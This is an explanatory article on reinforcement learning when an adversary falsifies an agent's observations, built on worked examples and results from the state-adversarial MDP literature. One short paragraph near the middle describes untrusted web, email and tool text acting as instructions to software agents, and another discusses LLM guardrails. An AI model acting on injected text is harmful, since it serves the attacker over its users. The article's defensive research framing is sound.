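# Robust reinforcement learning when an adversary corrupts the observations

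## Acting on reports that may be false

Robust reinforcement learning under corrupted observations studies how an agent should choose each action when an adversary may falsify the information the agent relies on. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, the agent is a program that learns, largely by trial and error, how to collect reward over time. Much of the basic theory assumes that the agent knows what situation it is in. Here, the adversary knows the true situation and shows the agent something else, within limits, to make it earn as little reward as possible. The adversary changes only the information, so any harm comes from the action the agent chooses based on a false report.

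The usual example is a car that steers by GPS. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes a drawing of one that hits a wall because it plans its route from slightly wrong coordinates. The error changes the route the car chooses without changing its actual position.

We can check the definitions by hand with a simpler vehicle, a driverless shuttle on a ring road with five stops, numbered 1 to 5. At every time step it moves to the next stop, returning to 1 after 5. Each stop needs its own docking manoeuvre. The right manoeuvre earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but the shuttle learns its score only after the run. It knows its location only from a GPS receiver, and an adversary with a transmitter can make the receiver show either the true stop or the next one. The shuttle is equally likely to start at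 any of the five stops.

### The decision problem and the adversary

Without the transmitter, the shuttle faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For the shuttle, the state is the true stop and the actions are the five manoeuvres.

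A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy looks only at what the agent sees now, while a history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done. Either kind may be deterministic or may toss coins. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and the value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is the return it brings on average from there:

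$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

One can interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability, at each step, that the process ends and earns no further reward. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces this interpretation to the model's beginnings in the 1950s. With $\gamma=0.9$, a shuttle that always docks correctly has a return of $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

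When the agent sees the true state, a single deterministic memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra credit this result to Howard in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this guarantee no longer holds when reports may be false.

Their model, the state-adversarial MDP, adds one object to the list above, a report set $B(s)$ containing the reports the adversary may give when the true state is $s$. At each step, the adversary sees $s$ and picks a report from $B(s)$. The agent sees only the report and picks an action $a$. The reward and the next state depend on $a$ and the true $s$. For the shuttle, $B(1)=\{1,2\}$, $B(2)=\{2,3\}$, and so on around to $B(5)=\{5,1\}$. A shuttle that trusts its receiver earns 10 if the transmitter is off and nothing if the adversary always shows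 the next stop.

### Noisy sensors and uncertain dynamics

Two older models look much like this one.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent also fails to see the state. It receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o|s)$, which is part of the problem's description. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes perceives a corridor as a corner. A POMDP can also describe a GPS receiver that jumps one stop ahead a quarter of the time because of electrical noise, since the error rate stays the same if the shuttle changes its policy. An adversary would adapt to the new policy, so a single POMDP cannot express the worst case.

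In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state but is unsure of the dynamics. The transition probabilities $P$ may be anything in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return, $\sup_\pi\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathcal{R}(\pi,P)$. Grand-Clément describes this as a game against "Nature". It suits problems such as ice on the ring road, or a robot whose limbs weigh more than the designer assumed. Many papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean this problem, which is easily confused with that of corrupted observations because the formulas are nearly the same. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the versions for observations, actions and dynamics one after another, and each is a maximum over policies of a minimum over whatever the adversary controls. The shuttle's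 problem differs from a robust MDP because the shuttle knows the dynamics but is unsure where it is.

The adversary gives report $r$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(r|s)$. If $\nu$ is fixed and the agent knows it, then $\nu$ is an observation channel and the agent faces an ordinary POMDP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They pair it with a result from the 2020 work, which fixes the agent's memoryless policy instead. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the reports in $B(s)$ and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

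Taken alone, each side's problem is of a familiar type, but the agent's is much harder. The adversary sees the state and can use standard methods. The agent must solve a POMDP, and Zhang and colleagues note that the solvers available in 2021 could handle only problems much smaller than those common in deep reinforcement learning.

### Beliefs

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a belief $b$, a probability for each state it might be in, given everything it has seen and done. In a POMDP the belief is all the agent needs to remember. Kaelbling and colleagues derive the update from Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and then receives report $r$. With the adversary's rule $\nu$ in the place of a sensor's error rates, the new belief is

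$$b'(s') = \frac{\nu(r|s')\sum_{s}p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(r|a,b)}.$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor $\nu(r|s')$ weights each possible new state $s'$ by the probability of receiving report $r$ in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shuttle's belief is 0.6 on stop 1 and 0.4 on stop 2. After it moves to the next stop, the belief is 0.6 on stop 2 and 0.4 on stop 3. The receiver then shows 3. If the adversary shifts the reading at random a quarter of the time, the receiver shows 3 with probability 1/4 when the shuttle is at stop 2 and 3/4 when it is at stop 3. The weights are $0.6\times 0.25=0.15$ for stop 2 and $0.4\times 0.75=0.30$ for stop 3. Normalizing them gives a new belief of 1/3 on stop 2 and 2/3 on stop 3.

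The calculation requires $\nu$, the adversary's rule for altering reports. From the same report, an agent that assumes the receiver is accurate becomes certain that it is at stop 3, while one that assumes constant shifting becomes equally certain that it is at stop 2. The adversary chooses $\nu$ based on how the agent will interpret the reports, so the agent cannot estimate $\nu$ from past runs and rely on the estimate to remain accurate.

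### Max-min and min-max

The way out is to treat the two rules together, as a zero-sum game: whatever the agent gains, the adversary loses. Let $V(\pi,\nu)$ be the agent's expected return from the given starting distribution. The guaranteed value is

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu),$$

the most the agent can secure when it fixes its policy and the adversary then responds. Reversing the order gives $\min_\nu\max_\pi V(\pi,\nu)$, where the adversary fixes its rule and the agent responds. Max-min never exceeds min-max, since it cannot hurt to know the other side's rule before choosing one's own.

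The max-min and min-max values can differ. Suppose that both players on the ring road must use deterministic memoryless rules. To be safe at stop 1, the shuttle has to make the stop-1 manoeuvre on both a "1" and a "2". To be safe at stop 2, it has to make the stop-2 manoeuvre on both a "2" and a "3". These requirements conflict on a "2", and the same conflict arises between any two neighbouring stops. At most two of the five stops can therefore be safe, so the max-min value is $0.4\times 10=4$. If the adversary commits first instead, it needs at least three different reports for the five stops, because each report can cover at most two. A shuttle that knows the adversary's rule can dock correctly at one stop per report, which guarantees three stops out of five and gives a min-max value of 6.

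Coin tosses close the gap between max-min and min-max. Suppose the shuttle tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to dock for the stop shown or the one before it. Exactly one of the two is right whatever the adversary does, so the shuttle's expected reward is 1/2 per step and 5 in total. This works even if the adversary knows the odds, provided that it cannot foresee the toss. The adversary can hold the shuttle to the same total by tossing one coin before the run, then showing the true stop throughout on heads and the next stop throughout on tails. Either way, the shuttle sees a receiver that advances one stop per step, which fits two starting points equally well, so it cannot average more than 1/2 per step. Max-min and min-max are therefore both 5, which is the minimax value of the game.

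Such agreement also occurs beyond the ring road. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, consider finite problems with a given starting distribution, where both players may remember everything and randomise. They prove that the agent's max-min policies are exactly the ones it plays in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only its own. They compute such pairs by turning the problem into a one-sided game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only signals.

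### The parts of an adversary model

Defining the worst case requires specifying what the adversary may report, what it remembers, and whether the adversary or the agent commits first.

The report set limits what the adversary can report. If it could report any observation in any state, reports would be worthless and the problem, as Zhang and colleagues remark, could become trivial. For numerical observations, the common choice is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which prevents any coordinate of the observation from moving by more than $\epsilon$ at any step. This treats every sensor alike, and *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) looks for non-uniform sets instead. A budget can also cover the whole run. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the perturbations of all time steps together must stay within $\epsilon$,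 so an attacker can save its budget for the moment when a false report does the agent the most harm.

Memory matters more than one might guess. The adversary that earned its keep above had to remember one coin toss. Take the memory away, and let it toss a fresh coin at every step. Any single report is as misleading as before. But the first time the receiver skips a stop or shows the same stop twice, the shuttle can tell which readings were false, and from then on it knows where it is. Its expected return rises from 5 to about 9.1. (An agent facing an adversary with memory must in turn hold beliefs about what the adversary remembers as well as about the state.)

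Zhang and colleagues assumed a memoryless adversary in 2020. This was reasonable because many known attacks compute the false report from the current input and a network with fixed parameters. The assumption describes those attacks adequately, but it can greatly underestimate the worst case against an agent with memory.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, reach a related conclusion for robust POMDPs, where nature picks the uncertain probabilities and the agent only partly observes the state. In their example, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes that probability change during the flight. The two cases have the same value in certain fully observed robust MDPs. They prove that the values can differ under partial observation, and that the value can also depend on whether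 nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing.

That last point concerns the order of moves within a step, and in the state-adversarial MDP the report always comes before the action. Commitment concerns who fixes an entire rule first. A company that ships a trained network with frozen weights has committed first, since an attacker can buy a copy and study it, so the guaranteed value is the relevant one. Min-max fits the opposite case, such as when the defender has already recorded a jammer's habits. When the two values are equal, the order of commitment doesn't matter. But practical methods often restrict players to memoryless or deterministic rules, and then the values can differ again, as with 4 and 6.

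### Origins and present uses

Planning against the worst case is older than reinforcement learning. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces minimax control of uncertain systems to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) studied systems whose unknown quantities are known only to lie in given sets, with no probabilities attached. They turned the control problem into a sequence of minimax choices and studied what summary of the past a controller has to keep. This summary is a worst-case counterpart of the belief.

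Game theorists were meanwhile studying players who know different things about the game they are in, which is how *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) defines the field. Some of the first research, in the 1960s, was for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose negotiators could not be sure of the other side's arsenal. One theme of this research was that a player who acts on private knowledge may reveal it, a problem that the adversary with the fresh coins also faces.

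Machine learning researchers first approached the subject through attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed that small changes to the input ruin trained Atari agents' play. The formal model followed in 2020, and researchers still build on it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), for instance, draws on it for groups of agents that must find their way without colliding while someone corrupts what each agent sees. For self-driving cars, Xu and colleagues point to cameras and laser scanners as the exposed inputs.

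*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies the 2020 theorems to conversations with language models and concludes that static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness. This conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. They show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, but a policy that isn't best from every state can still carry a guarantee. For example, the shuttle's coin toss is a static rule, and it guarantees 5 out of 10 against any adversary.

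Software agents are perhaps the closest modern counterpart to the shuttle. They act on what they read in web pages, emails, database records and the output of other programs. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, models them with an adversarial version of the POMDP and stresses that text from an untrusted source can work as an instruction as well as a statement of fact. The state-adversarial MDP can represent both, since a report matters only through the action it leads to. The report set is harder to define. A few metres is a sensible limit for a shifted GPS position, but a small edit to a tool's output can greatly distort it, since changing one word can reverse its meaning.

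## A three-state problem: defining value and the best policy

On the ring road, we judged the shuttle's policies by their average return over five equally likely starting stops. The best policy for an MDP is usually defined more strictly, as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a policy may not exist when reports can be false, using a counterexample small enough to solve by hand.

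Its three states form a circle. The agent can stay where it is (action 1) or move to the next state (action 2), which from state 3 means state 1. Moving out of state 1 pays 1, and so does staying in state 2 or state 3. Nothing else pays. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The adversary may show any of the three states at any time, which makes $B(s)=\{1,2,3\}$ for every $s$. (The transition list printed in the paper's appendix takes the agent from state 2 to state 3 under action 1, which contradicts the rewards and the text around it. The values below follow the rewards and the text.)

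An agent that sees the true state can earn 100 from any start by moving out of state 1 and staying in state 2 or 3.

### The value of a policy under attack

Suppose the agent uses a memoryless policy $\pi$ and the adversary always shows the report $\nu(s)$ in state $s$. The agent then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The two rules together act like one ordinary policy that sees the true state, so the usual recursion for values still works:

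$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy and a fixed adversary (Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper). The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

The policy that was best when the agent saw the true state moves on the report "1" and stays on "2" or "3". In state 1 the adversary shows "2", so the agent stays when it should have moved. In states 2 and 3 the adversary shows "1", so the agent moves when it should have stayed. Every reward is then 0, so the policy's value is 0 from all three states, down from 100 from each without the adversary.

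Here one can guess the worst adversary. In general someone has to search for it, and even three states allow 27 ways of assigning a report to each state. Theorem 2 makes the search manageable. Start with any guess $V$ at the values and apply the worst-case Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s)=\min_{r\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|r)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

For each state, this procedure tries every report the adversary may give, computes the return that would follow if the guessed value of the next state were correct, and keeps the lowest return.

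Repeating the step always leads to the right answer, because the operator is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, then for any given report the sums they produce differ by at most $\gamma d$, since the guess enters only through an average multiplied by $\gamma$. The minimum over reports also differs by at most $\gamma d$, because when every option shifts by at most that much, so does the smallest. Each application therefore shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one set of values is left unchanged by the operator, and every starting guess converges to it. These are the values the policy guarantees from each state. With $\gamma=0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.01 within 917 rounds.

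### The adversary's own decision problem

The operator has the same form as the one for finding the best policy in an ordinary MDP, except that it takes a minimum instead of a maximum. This is because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP once the agent has fixed a memoryless policy. Zhang and colleagues prove the theorem by writing out that MDP.

If the adversary gives report $r$ in state $s$, the agent's policy turns the report into an action and the environment responds, so the next state is $s'$ with probability

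$$\hat p(s'|s,r)=\sum_a\pi(a|r)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

Reports outside $B(s)$ carry a penalty so large that the best adversary never uses them.

The standard results for ordinary MDPs now apply to the attacker, but the agent has no comparable guarantee. Against an agent without memory, a worst adversary exists, and it can be deterministic and memoryless. A single such rule does the most damage from every starting state.

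### No memoryless policy is best from every state

With two actions and three reports, there are eight deterministic memoryless policies. Six of them move on at least one report and stay on at least one other. The adversary can make any of these six take the wrong action in every state, so their value is 0 everywhere.

The remaining two policies ignore the reports. An agent that always stays earns 0 from state 1 and 100 from states 2 and 3. An agent that always moves goes round the circle and collects a reward each time it leaves state 1, which happens every three steps. Its value from state 1 is $1/(1-\gamma^3)\approx 33.67$. The same rewards begin one step later from state 3 and two steps later from state 2, so the values there are 33.33 and 33.00.

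Now suppose the agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin at every step. Exactly one action in each state gives a reward of 1, so the agent earns 1/2 per step on average, and every state has a value of 50. The adversary cannot change this, because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the reported state.

None of the eight deterministic policies does at least as well as the coin from all three states. Always staying comes closest, but it earns nothing from state 1. This proves Theorem 3, that when an adversary corrupts the observations, there may be no deterministic policy that does at least as well as a given random policy from every state. In an ordinary MDP, there always is one.

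Theorem 4 shows that no best policy exists, even if policies may choose actions at random. A best policy would have to do at least as well as always staying, which earns 100 from states 2 and 3. Since 100 is the maximum, the agent could never risk missing a reward there. The adversary may show any of the three reports in state 2, so the agent would have to stay with certainty on all of them. It would then earn 0 from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50.

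Zhang and colleagues thought this meant that the classic definition of optimality probably doesn't suit the problem. They suggested that later work try another definition or allow policies that depend on history.

### Remembering the past does not produce one either

On the ring road, memory let the shuttle expose an adversary who tossed a fresh coin at every step. But in 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues returned to the same three states and proved that even with memory, no policy is best from every state (their Theorem 2.2).

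Suppose there were one. As before, it would need to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, and at least 50 from state 1. Let the agent start in state 1 with an adversary that always reports the true state. The agent sees "1" at every step for as long as it stays. It cannot stay forever, because then it would earn nothing. So there is a first step $n$ at which it moves with positive probability, after seeing only "1" and staying at every earlier step.

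Now let the agent start in state 3, and let the adversary report "1" at every step. The agent sees the same history, so it stays in state 3 until step $n$ and then moves with the same positive probability. If it moves, it loses a reward it would have received by staying, so its expected return is below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof depends on the agent not observing its rewards. Staying in state 3 gives a reward of 1 at every step and staying in state 1 gives 0, so an agent that observed its rewards could immediately tell the two states apart.

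### What a fixed start repairs

The contradiction arises from asking one policy to be best from three starting states when the agent cannot tell which one it is in. If the problem specifies how likely each starting state is, we can instead define the best policy as the one with the highest guaranteed return on average. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and memory is unrestricted.

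The papers do not work out how this affects the three-state problem. We calculated the numbers from here to the end of the next part ourselves, and we show enough of the steps to check them.

If the agent knows it begins in state 1, it can move once and then stay forever. This policy counts steps and ignores every report, so no adversary can affect it, and it earns 1 at every step for a total of 100.

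A memoryless policy cannot count. The adversary can show the same report throughout, so any differences between the agent's responses to different reports only give the adversary more choice. The best memoryless policy therefore moves with the same probability $q$ whatever it sees, and its three values satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}V_1&=q(1+\gamma V_2)+(1-q)\gamma V_1,\\ V_2&=(1-q)(1+\gamma V_2)+q\gamma V_3,\\ V_3&=(1-q)(1+\gamma V_3)+q\gamma V_1.\end{aligned}$$

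$V_1$ is largest when $q$ is close to 0.1. The values there are about 60.7 from state 1, 65.9 from state 2 and 63.4 from state 3, which one can confirm by substituting them back into the equations. So if the agent starts in state 1, being able to count adds almost 40 to the value.

Now suppose all three starting states are equally likely. If the adversary always shows "1", the reports carry no information. Imagine three copies of the agent, one in each state, all using the same policy and the same coin tosses. They always take the same action, so they always occupy three different states. Two of them receive a reward when they stay, but only one does when they move. Their returns add up to at most $2\times100=200$, so no policy can average more than $200/3\approx66.7$. Always staying achieves this average against every adversary, so 66.7 is the minimax value.

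This also shows how severe the conflict between starting states is. The proof of Theorem 2.2 needs only some loss from state 3, however small, but the bound of 200 means that any policy guaranteeing 50 from state 1 can guarantee at most 150 in total from the other two.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 | Uniform start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best policy for true states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
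| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Move once, then stay | 100 | 99 | 0 | 66.3 |

A small change in the start distribution can change which policy is best. Let $w$ be the probability of starting in state 1, and split the rest equally between states 2 and 3. Always staying earns $100(1-w)$, while moving once and then staying earns $49.5+50.5w$. Moving once is better when $w$ exceeds about 0.336, which is only slightly more than the one third of a uniform start.

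If the start distribution is unknown, the agent can still protect itself by drawing 0, 1 or 2 at random before the run, moving that many times, and then staying. From any starting state, two of the three draws bring it to a state where staying gives a reward, so it averages about 66.3 from each starting state. No policy can guarantee more than 66.7 from all three states, and no memoryless policy can guarantee more than 60.7. Memory therefore improves the guarantee, although it cannot produce a policy that is best from every state.

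Most research on practical training methods already uses a start distribution. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for example, defines the goal as the expected discounted return over the starting state, the policy and the adversary.

With a uniform start, no policy does better than always staying, which is deterministic and ignores history. This is a counterexample to a common summary of the 2020 theorems. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, for example, lists among them the result that optimal policies must be history-dependent or randomised.

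### If the agent could see its rewards

The adversary in this model can falsify the agent's observations of the state but cannot change the rewards. If the agent saw the rewards, it would have information that the adversary cannot corrupt.

An agent that sees its rewards could begin by staying for one step. If the reward is 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and keeps staying, for a return of 100. If the reward is 0, it is in state 1, so it moves once and then stays, for a return of 99. From a uniform start the average is $(99+100+100)/3\approx99.7$, compared with 66.7 when the rewards are hidden. No policy can do better, because the first step contributes at most 2/3 on average and all the later steps together contribute at most 99.

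There is still no policy that is best from every state. To earn 100, the agent must move on its first step if it starts in state 1 and stay if it starts in state 2, and the adversary can show it the same first report in both cases. But the agent now loses only one reward as a result. A description of a state-adversarial MDP should therefore specify whether the agent sees its rewards, just as it specifies $B(s)$. In the one-sided game that Kaplowitz and colleagues use, the agent does not see them. A memoryless policy could not use past rewards even if the agent saw them.

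### False reports that keep the best action

One objection to the three-state problem is that its adversary is unrealistically strong, because it can make a state where the agent should stay look exactly like one where it should move. Changing every pixel of a video game by an invisible amount doesn't make different states look the same. In Pong, for example, the altered image still shows the ball in its true position.

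Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, turned this thought into an assumption. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with no adversary. Write $A^*(s)$ for the set of best actions in $s$, meaning those with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$. The intrinsic neighbourhood of $s$ contains the allowed reports that call for the same best actions as $s$ itself:

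$$B^*(s)=\{r\in B(s):\ A^*(r)=A^*(s)\}.$$

Their "consistency assumption of policy" is that $B(s)=B^*(s)$ for every state $s$, where $B(s)$ contains everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. The follow-up by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, instead defines an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary may only give reports from $B^*(s)$.

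Under either version, one policy is best for every state. It is the deterministic, memoryless policy that is best without an adversary. Whatever report the adversary chooses, the best action for the report is also a best action for the true state. The agent therefore acts optimally at every step and earns its full ordinary return, which no policy can exceed.

The three-state problem violates the assumption in every state. The best action is to move in state 1 and to stay in states 2 and 3, so $B^*(1)=\{1\}$ and $B^*(2)=B^*(3)=\{2,3\}$, but $B(s)$ contains all three states. If the adversary could only swap states 2 and 3, the agent would earn 100, the same as with no adversary. The shuttle's problem also violates the assumption, because each stop needs its own docking manoeuvre.

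The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, so its usefulness depends on how often the assumption holds. Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare when the state space is continuous. They prove that every exceptional state lies within $\epsilon$ of a state with tied best actions or of a certain kind of jump in $Q^*$. From this they estimate that the exceptional set has a volume of around $\epsilon^d$ in $d$ dimensions, which would be tiny for images.

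That estimate is too optimistic for most problems with more than one dimension. It fits exceptions around isolated points, but two regions with different best actions usually meet along a line or surface. If a straight line divides a unit square in half, the states within $\epsilon$ of it fill a strip of area $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ that is 2% of the square, whereas $\epsilon^2$ is 0.01%. With images the strip can be much wider, since an attacker who changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ moves the whole image by far more than $\epsilon$.

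A better argument for the same conclusion is that near a boundary where $Q^*$ is smooth, both actions are almost equally good, so picking the wrong one loses little. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a report within $\epsilon$ of the truth makes the ordinary best policy lose at most $2L\epsilon$ at any one step and $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. This bound doesn't assume that the best action stays the same. However, small losses at each step can add up to a large total. In the three-state problem, the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 99, so one mistake loses only 1, but the adversary causes a mistake at every step, for a total loss of 100.

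### The operator behind the theorem, and its tests

To compute values under attack without fixing the policy first, Li and colleagues define another operator. It lets the agent choose the best-looking action for the report and then scores that action in the true state:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{r\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(r,a')\big)\Big].$$

This operator is not a contraction, unlike the one for a fixed policy. The proof of the theorem relies on the operator leaving $Q^*$ unchanged in the intrinsic problem, but it changes $Q^*$ in the three-state problem. Starting from $Q^*$, one application lowers the value of the right action from 100 to $1+0.99\times99=99.01$. Repeated applications lower the value of the right action to 1 and the wrong one to 0, which are the values under attack of the policy that guarantees nothing. So where the assumption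 fails, the procedure can converge to a very poor policy even though better ones exist.

Small changes to the input can ruin agents that aim for the ordinary best policy, even when that policy is itself robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to approximate $Q^*$, and standard training keeps its average error small. The error can still be large in small regions of the state space, and an attacker needs only one such region nearby. They construct an MDP in which an approximation with an arbitrarily small average error picks a wrong action in very few states, yet every state has a misleading report within $\epsilon$ of it. If the largest error is small, only states near a boundary between best actions remain vulnerable.

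Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore looks for the report within $\epsilon$ at which the network's error is largest, and gives more weight to the samples with the largest errors. They tested it on four Atari games. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes ten small steps that make the network's preferred action less likely. All the robust agents trained with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, or one brightness level. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes. The CAR-DQN scores are for the version that uses computed bounds on the network's output in training.

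| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, 5/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 |

At the attack budget used in training, the attack barely lowers CAR-DQN's scores, as the theory predicts for an optimal policy. Scores without an attack are harder to compare because CAR-DQN started from an already trained standard agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps. The extra training may explain some of its lead in RoadRunner.

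Li and colleagues also varied the error measure alone. In RoadRunner, agents that minimised the average error or the average squared error scored 0 under attack, while CAR-DQN scored 48,230. Pong and BankHeist showed the same pattern. Freeway was a partial exception. The agent trained on squared error scored 21.7 under attack and 21.8 without one, so it was robust, but it played worse than the others.

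These results support the training method more directly than they support the assumption. Nobody knows $Q^*$ for these games, so we can't tell from the scores how often a perturbation changes the best action. CAR-DQN's drop to 15,592 on RoadRunner at 5/255 could mean that the assumption fails there, or only that the agent never trained against perturbations that large. RADIAL-DQN, a competing method, scored 23,248 under the same attack, so at least some of the loss comes from CAR-DQN itself.

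The 2025 paper also tests a version of the method for PPO, an algorithm that trains the policy directly, on four simulated robots. The robots choose from a continuous range of actions, whereas the theorem assumes a finite set. Under the worst of six attacks, the return of the running Halfcheetah fell only from 5,053 to 4,860 and that of Walker2d from 4,755 to 4,303. Ant dropped from 5,029 to 3,099, and the one-legged Hopper lost more than half of its return, falling from 3,711 to 1,652. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) has since adopted the intrinsic formulation, in which the two goals coincide in theory, to study why they conflict in training.

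## A two-step reporting game: updating beliefs on false reports

In the three-state problem, the adversary could give any report in any state, so it could always make the reports worthless. Adversaries are usually more limited. For example, a GPS position that is wrong by a few metres still rules out most of the map, and the agent must work out which of the remaining places it is in. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a small game in which one can follow this reasoning exactly, and used it to measure how much an agent loses when its adversary has memory.

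The agent starts in state 0 and knows it. Action A takes it to state 2 or state 3, each with probability 1/2. Action B takes it to state 1 or state 2, again with equal probability. (Action C costs 10 at this point, so the agent never picks it.) The adversary sees the new state and gives a report. The agent then acts once more, and the game ends with one of these payoffs:

| True state | A | B | C |
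|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

States 1, 2 and 3 form a circle, and in each of them the adversary can report either the true state or the next one. The report sets are $B(1)=\{1,2\}$, $B(2)=\{2,3\}$ and $B(3)=\{3,1\}$, where $B$ is unrelated to action B. In state 0 the adversary can only report 0. There is no discounting, so the return is the final payoff.

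Only action B in state 2 earns anything, and playing B in the wrong state loses 2. If the reports were always true, the agent would play B in state 2 and C in the other two states. It would earn 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, whether it had started with A or B.

### What a report of 3 means after action A

After the agent plays A, but before any report arrives, it assigns probability 1/2 to state 2 and 1/2 to state 3. A report of 2 can only come from state 2, and a report of 1 can only come from state 3, so the agent learns the state from either one. A report of 3 could come from either state.

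Let $q_s$ be the probability that the adversary reports truthfully in state $s$. By Bayes' rule, the probability $p$ of state 2 after a report of 3 is

$$p=\frac{\tfrac12(1-q_2)}{\tfrac12(1-q_2)+\tfrac12 q_3}=\frac{1-q_2}{1-q_2+q_3}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the agent is in state 2 and the adversary lies about it. The denominator adds the probability that the agent is in state 3 and the adversary tells the truth.

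With this belief, action B earns $2p-2(1-p)=4p-2$ on average, and action C earns $-p$. Action A earns $p-2$, which is never better than C. So B is better than C when $4p-2>-p$, or $p>0.4$. The agent should choose B even when state 3 is somewhat more likely than state 2, because C also loses 1 in state 2.

The belief depends entirely on the rule that the adversary follows:

| Adversary's rule after action A | Belief in state 2 after report 3 | Best action | Expected payoff |
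|---|---:|---|---:|
| Always reports the truth | 0 | C | 0 |
| Reports 3 half the time in state 2, always in state 3 | 1/3 | C | −1/3 |
| Reports 3 two thirds of the time in state 2, always in state 3 | 0.4 | B or C | −0.4 |
| Reports 3 in both states | 1/2 | B | 0 |
| Reports 3 in state 2 and 1 in state 3 | 1 | B | 2 |

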